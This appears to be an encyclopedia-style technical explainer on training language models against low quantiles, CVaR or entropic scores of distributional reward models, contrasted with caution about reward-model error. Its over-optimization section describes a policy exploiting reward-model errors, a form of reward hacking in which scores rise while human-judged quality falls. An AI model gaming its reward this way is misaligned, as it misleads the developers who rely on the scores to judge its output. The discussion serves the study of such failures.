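# Risk-Averse Policy Optimization Against Low Quantiles of Predicted Human Judgment

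## What is a reward model that predicts a spread of human judgment?

Risk-averse policy optimization against low quantiles of predicted human judgment is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It changes one part of a standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model, called a reward model, learns from human judgments to score answers to prompts. Most reward models give each answer a single score. The reward models used here predict the range of scores that different people would give, and developers train the language model to do well at the low end of that range.

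### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and it then tends to reproduce whatever that writing contained, including harmful and biased passages. RLHF uses people's judgments to change this behaviour in three steps. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it the currently dominant technique for doing so.

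Step 1 is to collect judgments. Raters read a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one, or they rate one answer on a short scale, for example from 0 to 4. Comparisons are the usual choice because people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

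Step 2 is to fit the reward model. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

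Step 3 trains the language model against the reward model. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(answer) − κ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and the weight κ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats RLHF as collective decision-making, gives the exact solution for the ideal case. The trained policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/κ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies an answer's probability relative to a rival's by 2.7 when κ = 1, and by 148 when κ = 0.2.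 As a result, a small error in how the reward model combines people's judgments can cause a large shift in what the policy writes.

### Hidden context

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around one true score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, argued that much of this disagreement comes from what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not part of the reward model's input.

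The main example is a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. In one part, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and in the other, the less harmful one. If a user asks what tools it takes to cut down a stop sign, raters would choose a clear list of tools as more helpful but a polite refusal as less harmful. Once a developer pools the two parts, the reward model receives a prompt, two answers and a choice, but no record of whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harm.

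The rater's identity is also hidden context, since developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. Other hidden context includes the rater's mistakes and moods, and the day of the judgment if it made a difference.

Disagreement of this kind is common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated the same answer from 0 to 4. On helpfulness, 43 percent of answers received ratings at least two points apart, and 24 percent received both low and high ratings. How much people disagree depends on what they are judging. In another dataset, MultiPref, raters agreed completely on 87 percent of the harmlessness comparisons but took opposite sides on 43 percent of the helpfulness comparisons.

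### Why comparison training ranks answers by Borda count

A single score per answer has to combine these conflicting judgments. Ordinary comparison training orders answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average chance that a rater prefers the answer to another answer from the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the score generally does not reflect average utility, the average value that people place on the answer.

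The proof is short. Assume unlimited comparisons between all pairs in the pool, and a reward model free to give every answer any score.

1. Nudging the score of answer A up or down changes the loss in proportion to a gap: the average win rate that the formula predicts for A, minus the average win rate that A really has.
2. Training settles where this gap is zero for every answer. There, the predicted average win rate of A equals its real one, which is its Borda count.
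3. Every answer faces the same pool of rivals (counting each as an even match for itself), so the predicted average win rate depends only on the answer's own score, and it rises as the score rises. The answer with the higher Borda count must therefore have the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a small example in which the two orderings differ. One group of raters scores three answers, A, B and C. Sixty percent of the raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value B at 3, and the other 10 percent, all of whom value A at 0, value B at 1. Everyone values C at 2.

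| Answer | Average value | Average chance of beating the other two | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

A has the highest average value by a wide margin, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to B. B still gets the top score, because it beats C 90 percent of the time, while A beats C only 60 percent of the time. The fitted scores imply that A would beat B in just 46 percent of comparisons. Each comparison records which response won but not by how much, so the reward model gets no information about how strongly A's supporters prefer it.

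That loss can hurt a minority who have a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families, and most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Comparison training then ranks grant information lower, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed it.

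Suppose raters compare an answer D with an alternative that they all value at 0. In one population, half the raters value D at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3. The average value of D is +1 in the first population and −1 in the second, but comparisons split evenly in both, so no statistical method that uses only comparisons can tell the two populations apart.

Halpern and colleagues trace the theorem's central identity to work that predates RLHF, by the mathematician Zermelo and by Bradley and Terry. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives another version of the proof. The theorem applies more narrowly in practice than its statement suggests. When the variation caused by hidden context has the same distribution for every answer, the Borda order and the average order coincide. Many developers also reduce several raters' choices to a majority vote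 before training, which replaces Borda count with a tally of majority contests won; in the example above, A would come first. And a real reward model cannot set every score freely, because one network scores all answers. Halpern and colleagues construct cases in which such a model ranks an answer below a rival that every rater likes less.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each answer. They built two of these distributional reward models.

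The Gaussian version outputs two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which together define a bell curve of scores. To compare two answers, imagine drawing one score from each curve. The chance that A's draw is the higher one is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with the preferred answer in the place of A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trace the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76 percent of the time. If both are 3, A wins 59 percent of the time.

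Training can infer an answer's spread from choices alone, using its pattern of wins across many rivals. An answer that divides people loses to some weak rivals and beats some strong ones. Raising its Bradley–Terry score would fit the wins over strong rivals better but the losses to weak ones worse. A larger spread s moves both predicted win rates toward 50 percent, which fits the data better, so training increases s.

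The categorical version replaces the bell curve with ten evenly spaced score levels between 0 and 1 and gives each answer a probability for every level. To find the chance that A beats B, it multiplies A's and B's probabilities for every pair of levels, then adds the products in which A's level is higher and half of those in which the levels are equal. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins. This version can represent two groups of people, one scoring near the top of the scale and one near the bottom. A bell curve has a single peak, which for the stop-sign request would fall at a middling score that perhaps nobody would give.

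To keep training stable, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave their categorical model a small bonus for spreading probability across the levels. This bonus can move some probability into the lowest levels even when raters' judgments don't put it there, which matters for any method that uses the low end of the distribution.

The first test of the method used an artificial problem with a known right answer. Each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. All raters valued numbers below 0.8 at face value. For numbers from 0.8 upward, half the raters assigned twice the face value and half assigned zero. The ordinary reward model's predictions closely followed the Borda count, while the distributional models predicted wide ranges for the alternatives above 0.8.

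The experimenters measured how much of the variation in predicted scores on the Anthropic data came from differences between answers, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the Gaussian model, the share from differences between answers was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons alone and 0.53 on the two together. For the categorical model, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The experimenters had altered the data to make the hidden context stronger. In the original data, a model could guess from the prompt whether answers had been judged on helpfulness or harmlessness, since harmful requests were mostly in the harmlessness part. They therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

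Later work found a weakness in the Gaussian loss, which treats a rater's scores for two answers as independent, although someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested the loss on MultiPref, where it picked the answer that raters preferred only 53 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a Bradley–Terry model. A revised version, which allows for this correlation and uses ties and strengths of preference as well as wins, matched the 66 percent. It was also better at identifying pairs that divided raters, scoring 0.62 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.55 for the original loss and 0.46 for the Bradley–Terry model. So a distributional reward model picks up some signal of disagreement that a single score lacks, but the signal is modest and depends on the loss.

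### What the predicted range stands for

The judgment spread is the range of scores one fixed answer would get as hidden context varies, because different people judge it or the same people apply different criteria. It is separate from the reward model's uncertainty from limited data, which more examples would reduce. If 60 percent of people like an answer and 40 percent dislike it, collecting more judgments will not remove the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that, for this reason, their models need not converge to a single score even with infinite data. A trained network has seen only finite data, so its predicted range may contain some of both. Careless ratings also widen the range, because a rater's random error counts as hidden context alongside considered disagreement.

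The scores in the range also have no fixed zero point or scale. Fang and colleagues proved that when a Gaussian model is trained only on comparisons, adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Neither change affects which of two answers has the higher 5th percentile, but multiplication changes the weight of the score relative to the KL penalty. Fang and colleagues fix both the zero point and the scale by adding coarse labels that place single answers above or below two quality thresholds.

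Step 3 of RLHF uses only one number per answer, even when the range of ratings is well estimated. As of September 2026, Wang and colleagues still describe the dominant reward models as reducing each answer to a single score. Their own model draws 32 sample scores for each answer and can report the average, the variance or any quantile, with the average as the default. The number a developer chooses determines what the policy learns to write, as the three answers in the table show. Training on the average favours A, and training on the ordinary Bradley–Terry score favours B. Training on the least favourable 5 percent of ratings, which are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, favours C, the answer with the lowest average.

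## What does it mean to score an answer by the low end of its ratings?

A low-end score sums up an answer's range of ratings in one number that gives extra weight to the lowest ones. The four main kinds are a low quantile, the average of the lowest ratings, the mean minus a penalty for spread, and the entropic value. They come from finance and decision theory, where the uncertainty is about future outcomes such as next year's profit on an investment. Here the uncertainty is about which rater one asks.

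Three new answers, rated from 1 to 10, show how the scores differ. Ninety percent of raters give answer A a 9, and the other 10 percent give it a 1. Everyone gives answer B a 7. For answer C, 97 percent of raters give an 8 and 3 percent give a 1.

| Answer | Mean | 5% quantile | 5% CVaR | Mean minus one standard deviation | Entropic value (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
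| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 7.79 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 6.65 |

A has the highest mean, C has the highest 5 percent quantile, and B comes first on the other three scores.

### The four scores

The α-quantile is the smallest score such that at least a share α of the ratings are at or below it. If the raters stand in line from the least to the most favourable, the 5 percent quantile is the rating given by the person 5 percent of the way along. For A, 10 percent of the raters gave a 1, so the 5 percent quantile is 1. It is 8 for C, because only 3 percent of the raters gave a 1 and the person at the 5 percent mark gave an 8.

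Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average rating of everyone in the line up to that mark. For C, the first 5 percent consists of 3 percent who gave a 1 and 2 percent who gave an 8, and the average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 8) / 5 = 3.8. Training code often uses an equivalent formula, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, adopt because it lets a program learn the cut-off η along with the policy:

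CVaR = the maximum over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] }

R is the rating a randomly chosen rater gives, and E is the average over raters. For C, the expression equals 2.6 at η = 5, 3.8 at η = 8 and −15.2 at η = 9. The maximum is at η = 8, which is the 5 percent quantile of C's ratings.

Many papers give a shorter definition of CVaR, the mean of all scores at or below the α-quantile. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) uses this one. The two definitions match when scores are continuous. Scores are roughly continuous in that paper because it applies CVaR to the many answers a policy samples, not to many people's ratings of one answer. The definitions can differ a lot when raters use a short scale. The α-quantile of C's ratings is 8 and no rating is higher, so the shorter definition gives the ordinary mean, 7.79, with no extra weight on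 low ratings.

The spread penalty subtracts λ times the standard deviation s, or λ times the variance s², from the mean. The standard deviation is 2.4 for A, 0 for B and 1.19 for C. If the penalty uses the standard deviation, A scores highest when λ is below 0.34, C when λ is between 0.34 and 0.66, and B when λ is above 0.66.

The entropic value is

V = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βR)]

The calculation replaces each rating R with exp(−βR), which is large for low ratings and small for high ones, then averages the results and converts the average back to the rating scale. For A with β = 0.5, a 9 becomes 0.011 and a 1 becomes 0.607. The average is 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 0.607 = 0.071, which converts back to 5.3. The 10 percent of raters who dislike A account for 86 percent of that average. V approaches the mean rating as β shrinks towards zero and the lowest rating anyone gives as β grows without limit.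 A scores highest for β below about 0.14, C for β between 0.14 and 0.41, and B for any larger β.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropic value V to choose among several sampled answers. Zou, Chen and colleagues note that V ranks answers in the same order as the average of −exp(−βR), which economists commonly use to describe a person who dislikes risk. With β = 0.5, raising one rating from 1 to 2 improves that average 1.65 times as much as raising one from 2 to 3.

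### What each score leaves out

The 5 percent quantile of C is 8 whether the unhappy 3 percent gave it a 1 or a 7, because a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the ratings below it are. A group smaller than α can have no effect on it. The quantile can also jump. If the share of people who give C a 1 grows from 3 to 4 percent, the quantile stays at 8, but at 5 percent it drops to 1. The CVaR declines more steadily, from 3.8 to 2.4 to 1.

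CVaR leaves out every rating above the mark. A's 5 percent CVaR would still be 1 if everyone who gave it a 9 gave it a 2 instead, or if half of the raters disliked it instead of a tenth. So a policy trained only on the 5 percent CVaR gains nothing by pleasing the other 95 percent of raters more.

A spread penalty depends on every rating, but it can also lower an answer's score when some raters like it more. Suppose everyone gives answer X a 5, while half the raters give answer Y a 5 and the other half give it a 9. Y's mean is 7 and its variance is 4, so its mean minus its variance is 3. X scores 5 and ranks higher, even though nobody likes it more than Y.

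Using the standard deviation doesn't remove the problem. With λ = 1, X and Y tie at 5. If only a tenth of the raters give Y a 9, its mean is 5.4 and its standard deviation is 1.2, so its score is 4.2, below X's 5. This can happen at any positive λ. At λ = 0.5, higher ratings from fewer than a fifth of the raters lower an answer's score if all the other raters give it the same rating.

Y has first-order stochastic dominance over X, which *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines as every quantile of Y being at least as high as the same quantile of X. The quantile, CVaR and the entropic value never rank a dominated answer higher than the one that dominates it. The 5 percent quantile and the 5 percent CVaR are 5 for both X and Y, so they rank the two equally, while the entropic value with β = 0.5 is 6.13 for Y and 5 for X.

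### When the scores agree

If an answer's ratings follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, all four scores equal the mean minus a penalty for spread.

| Score | Value for a bell curve |
|---|---|
| 5% quantile | μ − 1.64s |
| 1% quantile | μ − 2.33s |
| 5% CVaR | μ − 2.06s |
| Entropic value | μ − βs²/2 |

The last row follows because the average of exp(−βR) over a bell curve is exp(−βμ + β²s²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β gives μ − βs²/2.

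The Gaussian reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues outputs only μ and s, so a developer who uses it has no real choice to make between a quantile and CVaR. Both are standard-deviation penalties with a particular λ, and the 5 percent CVaR of a bell curve is almost the same as its 2 percent quantile. The entropic value is a variance penalty with λ = β/2. It can rank answers differently, because doubling s doubles a standard-deviation penalty but quadruples a variance penalty.

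Under the Gaussian model, every other score also has the spread penalty's fault. A bell curve with Y's mean and standard deviation has a 5 percent quantile of 3.7, although nobody rated Y below 5. Ranking by that quantile puts X, at 5, above Y. A categorical reward model can avoid this mistake if its probabilities are accurate.

### Coherent scores

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and called a measure coherent if it has all four. For ratings, the properties are as follows.

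1. If no rater lowers their rating, the score doesn't fall.
2. If every rating rises by the same amount, the score rises by that amount.
3. If every rating doubles, the score doubles, and likewise for any other positive factor.
4. If people rate two aspects of an answer separately and the developer adds the two ratings, the score of the totals is at least the sum of the two separate scores.

In finance, the fourth property rewards diversification, since two investments held together can offset each other's losses. The quantile lacks this property. Suppose 4 percent of raters give an answer's accuracy a 1, a different 4 percent give its tone a 1, and all other ratings are 8. The 5 percent quantile is 8 for each aspect, for a sum of 16. But 8 percent of raters give a total of 9, so the 5 percent quantile of the totals is 9. A developer who checked each aspect's quantile separately would find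 no problem, although 8 percent of raters were dissatisfied with something. The 5 percent CVaR is 2.4 for each aspect, so checking that instead would have revealed the problem.

All the scores have the second property. They differ on the others:

| Score | 1. Never falls when ratings rise | 3. Scales with the ratings | 4. Totals score at least the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
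| α-quantile | Yes | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus λ standard deviations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus λ times the variance | No | No | No |
| Entropic value | Yes | No | No |

CVaR is the only coherent cautious score in the table, but it belongs to a larger coherent family, the spectral risk measures, which Chittepu and colleagues describe as weighted averages of all the quantiles. For ratings, the weights can't increase from the lowest quantile to the highest. The paper's formula has the opposite rule because it is for costs. Equal weights on all the quantiles give the mean, while equal weights on the lowest 5 percent and none on the rest give the 5 percent CVaR. The α-quantile isn't in the family because it puts all the weight on one point and none on the worse ratings below it.

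A spectral measure can count satisfied raters while giving more weight to unhappy ones. With nine tenths of the weight on the mean and one tenth on the 5 percent CVaR, A scores 7.48, C 7.39 and B 7. With a quarter of the weight on the CVaR, the order reverses, and B scores 7, C 6.79 and A 6.4.

### The mean under the least favourable reweighting

Coherent scores can also be described in a way that Artzner and colleagues call scenario-based. A developer lists possible weightings of the raters, computes the mean rating under each, and keeps the lowest. Every coherent score can be computed this way for some set of weightings.

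For the 5 percent CVaR, the set contains every weighting in which no rater counts for more than 20 times their original share, since 1/0.05 = 20. The lowest mean comes from giving the least favourable raters as much weight as the limit allows. For C, the 3 percent who gave a 1 get 60 percent of the total weight, and raters who gave an 8 get the remaining 40 percent. The mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8, the same as before.

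This reading gives a reason to use a low-end score besides concern for dissatisfied people. The raters a developer hired may not resemble the people who will use the model, and the score is the mean rating the answer would get if people who rate it low made up a larger share of users than of raters.

The entropic value has a similar reading, except that it puts a price on reweighting instead of a limit. Zou and colleagues prove that

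V = the minimum over weightings Q of { mean rating under Q + (1/β) · KL(Q ‖ original weights) }

KL, which is also used to keep a policy close to its starting model, here measures how far the reweighted mix of raters is from the original mix. The minimum occurs when each rater's weight is proportional to exp(−βR). For C with β = 0.5, the 3 percent of raters who gave a 1 receive 51 percent of the total weight. The mean falls to 4.46, and adding the reweighting penalty of 2.19 gives 6.65.

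To get a penalty based on the standard deviation, Zou and colleagues use a different distance, the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared change in weight. If this divergence can be at most λ², the lowest possible mean is the ordinary mean minus λ standard deviations. For A with λ = 1, the weight of the unhappy tenth rises to 40 percent and the mean falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.8.

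The match is exact only if no weight is negative. Reaching the penalized score means multiplying each rater's weight by 1 − λ(R − μ)/s, which is negative for anyone who rates the answer more than s/λ above the mean. In the version of Y that a tenth of raters love, this factor is −2 for those raters, so their high ratings lower the score. Requiring the weights to be zero or more brings Y's score back up to 5, equal to X's.

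The quantile has no such reading. The lowest mean over a fixed set of weightings always has the fourth property, and the quantile doesn't.

### The case for the quantile

The quantile fails Artzner and colleagues' test, but it has an advantage that the other scores lack, and Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, built an axiomatic theory around it. Her subject is a person choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. She proved that the person ranks options by a fixed quantile exactly when their choices satisfy five conditions, as long as the possible outcomes can be put on a numerical scale. The conditions, restated here for ratings, are these:

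- Ordering: the choices form a consistent ranking.
- Pivotal monotonicity: each answer has a pivotal rating that decides its rank. Ratings above it can change freely as long as they don't fall below it, and ratings below it can change as long as they don't rise above it. Among answers that differ in this way, the one with the better pivotal rating ranks higher.
- Comparative probability: if one group of raters matters more than another in one comparison, changing what everyone else says doesn't strictly reverse this.
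- Non-degeneracy: at least one answer ranks above another.
- Event continuity: a strict preference survives a small enough change in the groups.

Most of Rostek's proof derives probabilities from choices. A developer already knows what share of raters gave each score, so pivotal monotonicity is the condition that matters here. It implies that an answer's score is always a rating that somebody gave, unlike A's mean of 8.2. It also implies that the ranking depends only on the order of the rating levels, so relabelling them without changing their order leaves the choice unchanged. She cites a theorem by Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only rules that are unaffected by such relabelling and also respect stochastic dominance.

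This matters because the gaps between rating levels are partly arbitrary. Nobody knows whether the step from 7 to 8 means as much to a rater as the step from 1 to 2. Suppose a developer gave the top of the scale more room by recoding every 8 as 30 and every 9 as 31. The 5 percent quantile would still favour C, but the 5 percent CVaR of C would rise from 3.8 to 12.6 and overtake B's, which stays at 7.

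Rostek also argues that quantiles discourage exaggeration. If a planner sets the size of a road network at the mean of what citizens ask for, people who want slightly more than average do best by asking for the maximum. If the planner uses the median, or any other fixed quantile, nobody gains by misreporting. She assumes that each citizen wants the result to be close to their true preference. Her argument doesn't apply to a rater who wants one answer to lose, because a dishonest rating of 1 can lower that answer's quantile as well as its mean.

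Rostek accepts Artzner and colleagues' criticism that the quantile doesn't reward diversification, and she advises against using it where spread itself is a concern. She thinks it suits people whose worry is downside risk, the chance of ending up below some level. In her model, a lower quantile always corresponds to more aversion to that risk, with the minimum the most averse and the maximum the least.

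### Scoring in stages

A developer might score an answer separately for the raters in each country and then combine the countries' scores. Ideally this would give the same result as scoring all the ratings together. It does for the mean, if each country is weighted by its number of raters.

Suppose the raters of C come from two equally large countries, and everyone who gave it a 1 lives in the first, where they are 6 percent of raters. The 5 percent quantile is 1 in the first country and 8 in the second. The 5 percent quantile of those two scores is 1, whereas pooling the ratings gives 8. If the raters who gave a 1 were spread evenly, both countries would score 8, and the quantile of the two scores would also be 8. The 5 percent CVaR has the same problem, since it is 3.8 for the pooled ratings but 1 when computed for each country and then across the two results.

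The entropic value is the same whether we pool all the ratings or score each country first and then combine the scores. With β = 0.5, the first country scores 5.85 and the second 8, and applying the formula again to those two scores gives 6.65, the pooled value. The exponential in the second step cancels the logarithm from the first, leaving one average of exp(−βR) over everyone inside the formula.

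Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that the entropic values are essentially the only scores that agree across every division into stages. The result covers scores that never fall when ratings rise, that shift by the same constant when every rating does, that depend only on the share of raters who gave each rating, and that register any loss affecting a positive share of people. The entropic values include two limiting cases, the mean (β = 0) and the lowest rating (β infinite). Negative values of β also qualify, but they favour disagreement instead of penalizing it.

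The idea of the proof is to break a distribution into many tiny coin flips.

1. Take a fair flip that adds or subtracts a small amount ε. A given score sets some price for it, the sure amount that would make the flip neutral. Only one β makes the entropic value set the same price.
2. String many such flips together, paying the price each time. Because the score agrees across stages, the whole sequence is neutral too, whenever one chooses to stop.
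3. Any bounded distribution of ratings can be approximated by running such a sequence and stopping at suitable points.
4. The price of the tiny flip therefore fixes the score of every distribution, and that score is the entropic value.

If adding a constant to every rating need not change the score by the same amount, a wider family of scoring rules remains possible. A developer may apply a fixed increasing function to every rating, average the results, and apply the inverse function to that average. This family excludes every quantile strictly between the minimum and the maximum, as well as CVaR at any α below 100 percent.

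Variance can also be computed in stages, since the total variance equals the average variance within countries plus the variance between the countries' means. For C, this is 1.38 + 0.04 ≈ 1.43. According to *Representation Results for Law Invariant Recursive Dynamic Deviation Measures and Risk Sharing*, variance is the only measure of spread of its kind that can be computed recursively in this way. But subtracting the variance from the mean within each country, and then again across the countries' scores, gives C a score of 3.87, compared with 6.36 for the pooled ratings. The staged score is lower because the second stage penalizes differences that the first stage's penalties created.

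A developer doesn't always want agreement across stages. The staged quantile for C is low because its critics all live in one country, and no score that uses only overall shares can reflect that. The practical difficulty with quantiles and CVaR is that the result depends on the choice of groups, which may have been made for convenience.

### How rescaling the rewards changes the caution

The entropic value is stable across stages but sensitive to the units of the ratings. If c is a positive number, then

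V with β, applied to ratings cR = c × (V with cβ, applied to ratings R)

Multiplying all the ratings by 5 therefore has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying β by 5. With β = 0.1 on the original scale, A comes first with 7.84, followed by C with 7.70 and B with 7. If the developer multiplies every rating by 5 and keeps β = 0.1, B comes first with 35, followed by C with 33.3 and A with 26.5. The same is true of a variance penalty, with λ in place of β.

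This is a practical problem for learned reward models. Fang and colleagues showed that comparisons alone don't determine the scale of a Gaussian reward model, so two models that predict the same preferences can have scores that differ by a factor of 5. The same β would then produce a cautious policy with one and a nearly neutral policy with the other. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the entropic value's caution, which Zou and colleagues count in its favour because a learned reward model has no natural zero point. But the model may have no natural unit either, and rescaling the scores does change the entropic value's caution.

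Quantiles, CVaR and the standard-deviation penalty all scale in proportion to the ratings, so multiplying every rating by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking of answers under any of them, only the balance with the KL penalty. With the entropic value, a constant greater than one moves the policy further from its starting model and also makes its target more cautious.

The effect of a given β or λ therefore depends on the score scale. In the categorical model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, score levels lie between 0 and 1, so β = 0.5 can put an answer's score at most about 0.06 below its mean, however much raters disagree. On the 10-point scale in the example, the same β lowers A's score by 2.9 points.

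## How does this differ from caution about the reward model's errors?

A reward model learns from limited data and makes mistakes, so many developers lower the score of any answer that it may have overrated. This is model-error pessimism. Like a spread penalty, it usually subtracts a multiple of a standard deviation from a mean, but its standard deviation measures the developer's uncertainty about the average rating. In a spread penalty, the standard deviation measures how much people's ratings of one answer vary.

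### Splitting the variance

Let R be the rating that a randomly chosen person gives an answer, and let θ be the real pattern of ratings, meaning the share of people who would give each score. The developer can only estimate θ. The variance of R then has two parts:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | θ)] + Var(E[R | θ])

E[Var(R | θ)] is the judgment spread, the variation between people that would remain even if the developer knew θ. Var(E[R | θ]) is the model error, the uncertainty about the average rating.

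In the earlier example, 90 percent of raters give answer A a 9 and 10 percent give it a 1. Suppose the developer has two reward models that fit the training data equally well. One predicts the real split, with a mean of 8.2 and a variance of 5.76. The other predicts an even split between 9 and 1, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 16. The judgment spread is the average of the two variances, 10.88. The model error is the variance of the two means, 2.56, and the total is 13.44. Enough ratings of A would show that the first model is right, which would reduce the model error to zero but leave a judgment spread of 5.76.

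*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) calls uncertainty epistemic if better data or models can reduce it and aleatoric if they can't, which are the standard statistical terms.

### Three ways to tell them apart

One test is whether more data shrinks the penalty. The standard deviation of A's ratings is 2.4 points. The standard error of the mean, which measures how far the average of a sample tends to fall from the true average, is 2.4 divided by the square root of the number of raters. If the sample average is 8.2, the two kinds of caution give these scores:

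| Raters | Standard error of the mean | Mean minus one standard error | 5% quantile among all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 8.08 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 0.012 | 8.19 | 1 |

The penalty for model error almost disappears, but the low quantile stays at 1 because a tenth of people still dislike the answer. A small sample can miss those people. With four raters, there is a 66 percent chance that none of them dislikes A, which would make the sample's 5 percent quantile 9. So a developer can also be wrong about the low quantile, and more data corrects that error without making the estimate converge to the mean.

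A mean minus some multiple of the standard error is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true mean exceeds with a chosen probability. Zou and colleagues prove a version that holds for several candidate answers at once:

true mean ≥ sample mean − c · s · √(log(K/δ)/n) − c · (b − a) · log(K/δ)/n

Here K is the number of candidates, n is the number of ratings per candidate, s is the standard deviation of those ratings, a and b are the ends of the rating scale, and c is a constant. The bound fails for at least one candidate with probability at most δ. With the constants from their appendix, ten candidates and δ = 5 percent, the bound for A is 0.73 points below the sample mean at 400 raters and 0.045 points below it at 40,000. The bound includes s because estimating an answer's average rating takes more ratings when people disagree about it. A lower confidence bound therefore also penalizes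 disagreement, but only while ratings are scarce.

Another difference is that model-error pessimism assumes there is one true score, usually the average rating, that the reward model could get wrong. When people's judgments vary, a 9 from one person and a 1 from another can both be accurate reports of what those people think.

The two kinds of caution also differ in who benefits. When a reward model overrates a badly written answer, correcting the error helps nearly every user. Caution about disagreement helps the people who would have given the low ratings, but it sometimes makes answers worse for everyone else.

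Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot, to which we add invented numbers. Suppose 5 percent of customers come from low-income families. They rate an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant a 2 and one that includes it a 9, while the other 95 percent rate the two answers 8 and 7. Leaving the grant out has the higher mean, 7.7 against 7.1, but including it has the higher 5 percent quantile, 7 against 2. A lower bound two standard errors below the mean favours including the grant when there are eight or fewer ratings and leaving it out when there are nine or more. Caution about the reward model's errors would therefore protect the low-income customers only until the developer collected more data.

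### Over-optimization

Model-error pessimism is meant to stop over-optimization. When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its score from that model usually keeps rising, but its quality as judged by people rises for a while and then often starts to fall.

This happens partly because choosing the highest score also selects for errors. Suppose a policy writes ten equally good answers and the reward model's score for each has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring answer is overrated by 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 answers, it is overrated by 3.2 points. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the top-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt. This limit applies when large errors are no more likely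 than under a bell curve of variance v.

Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The KL penalty limits this drift, but it also discourages changes that people would like.

### Scoring with an ensemble

A common way to estimate model error is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of newly added parts of the network and the order of the training data. Where their predictions differ, at least one model must be wrong.

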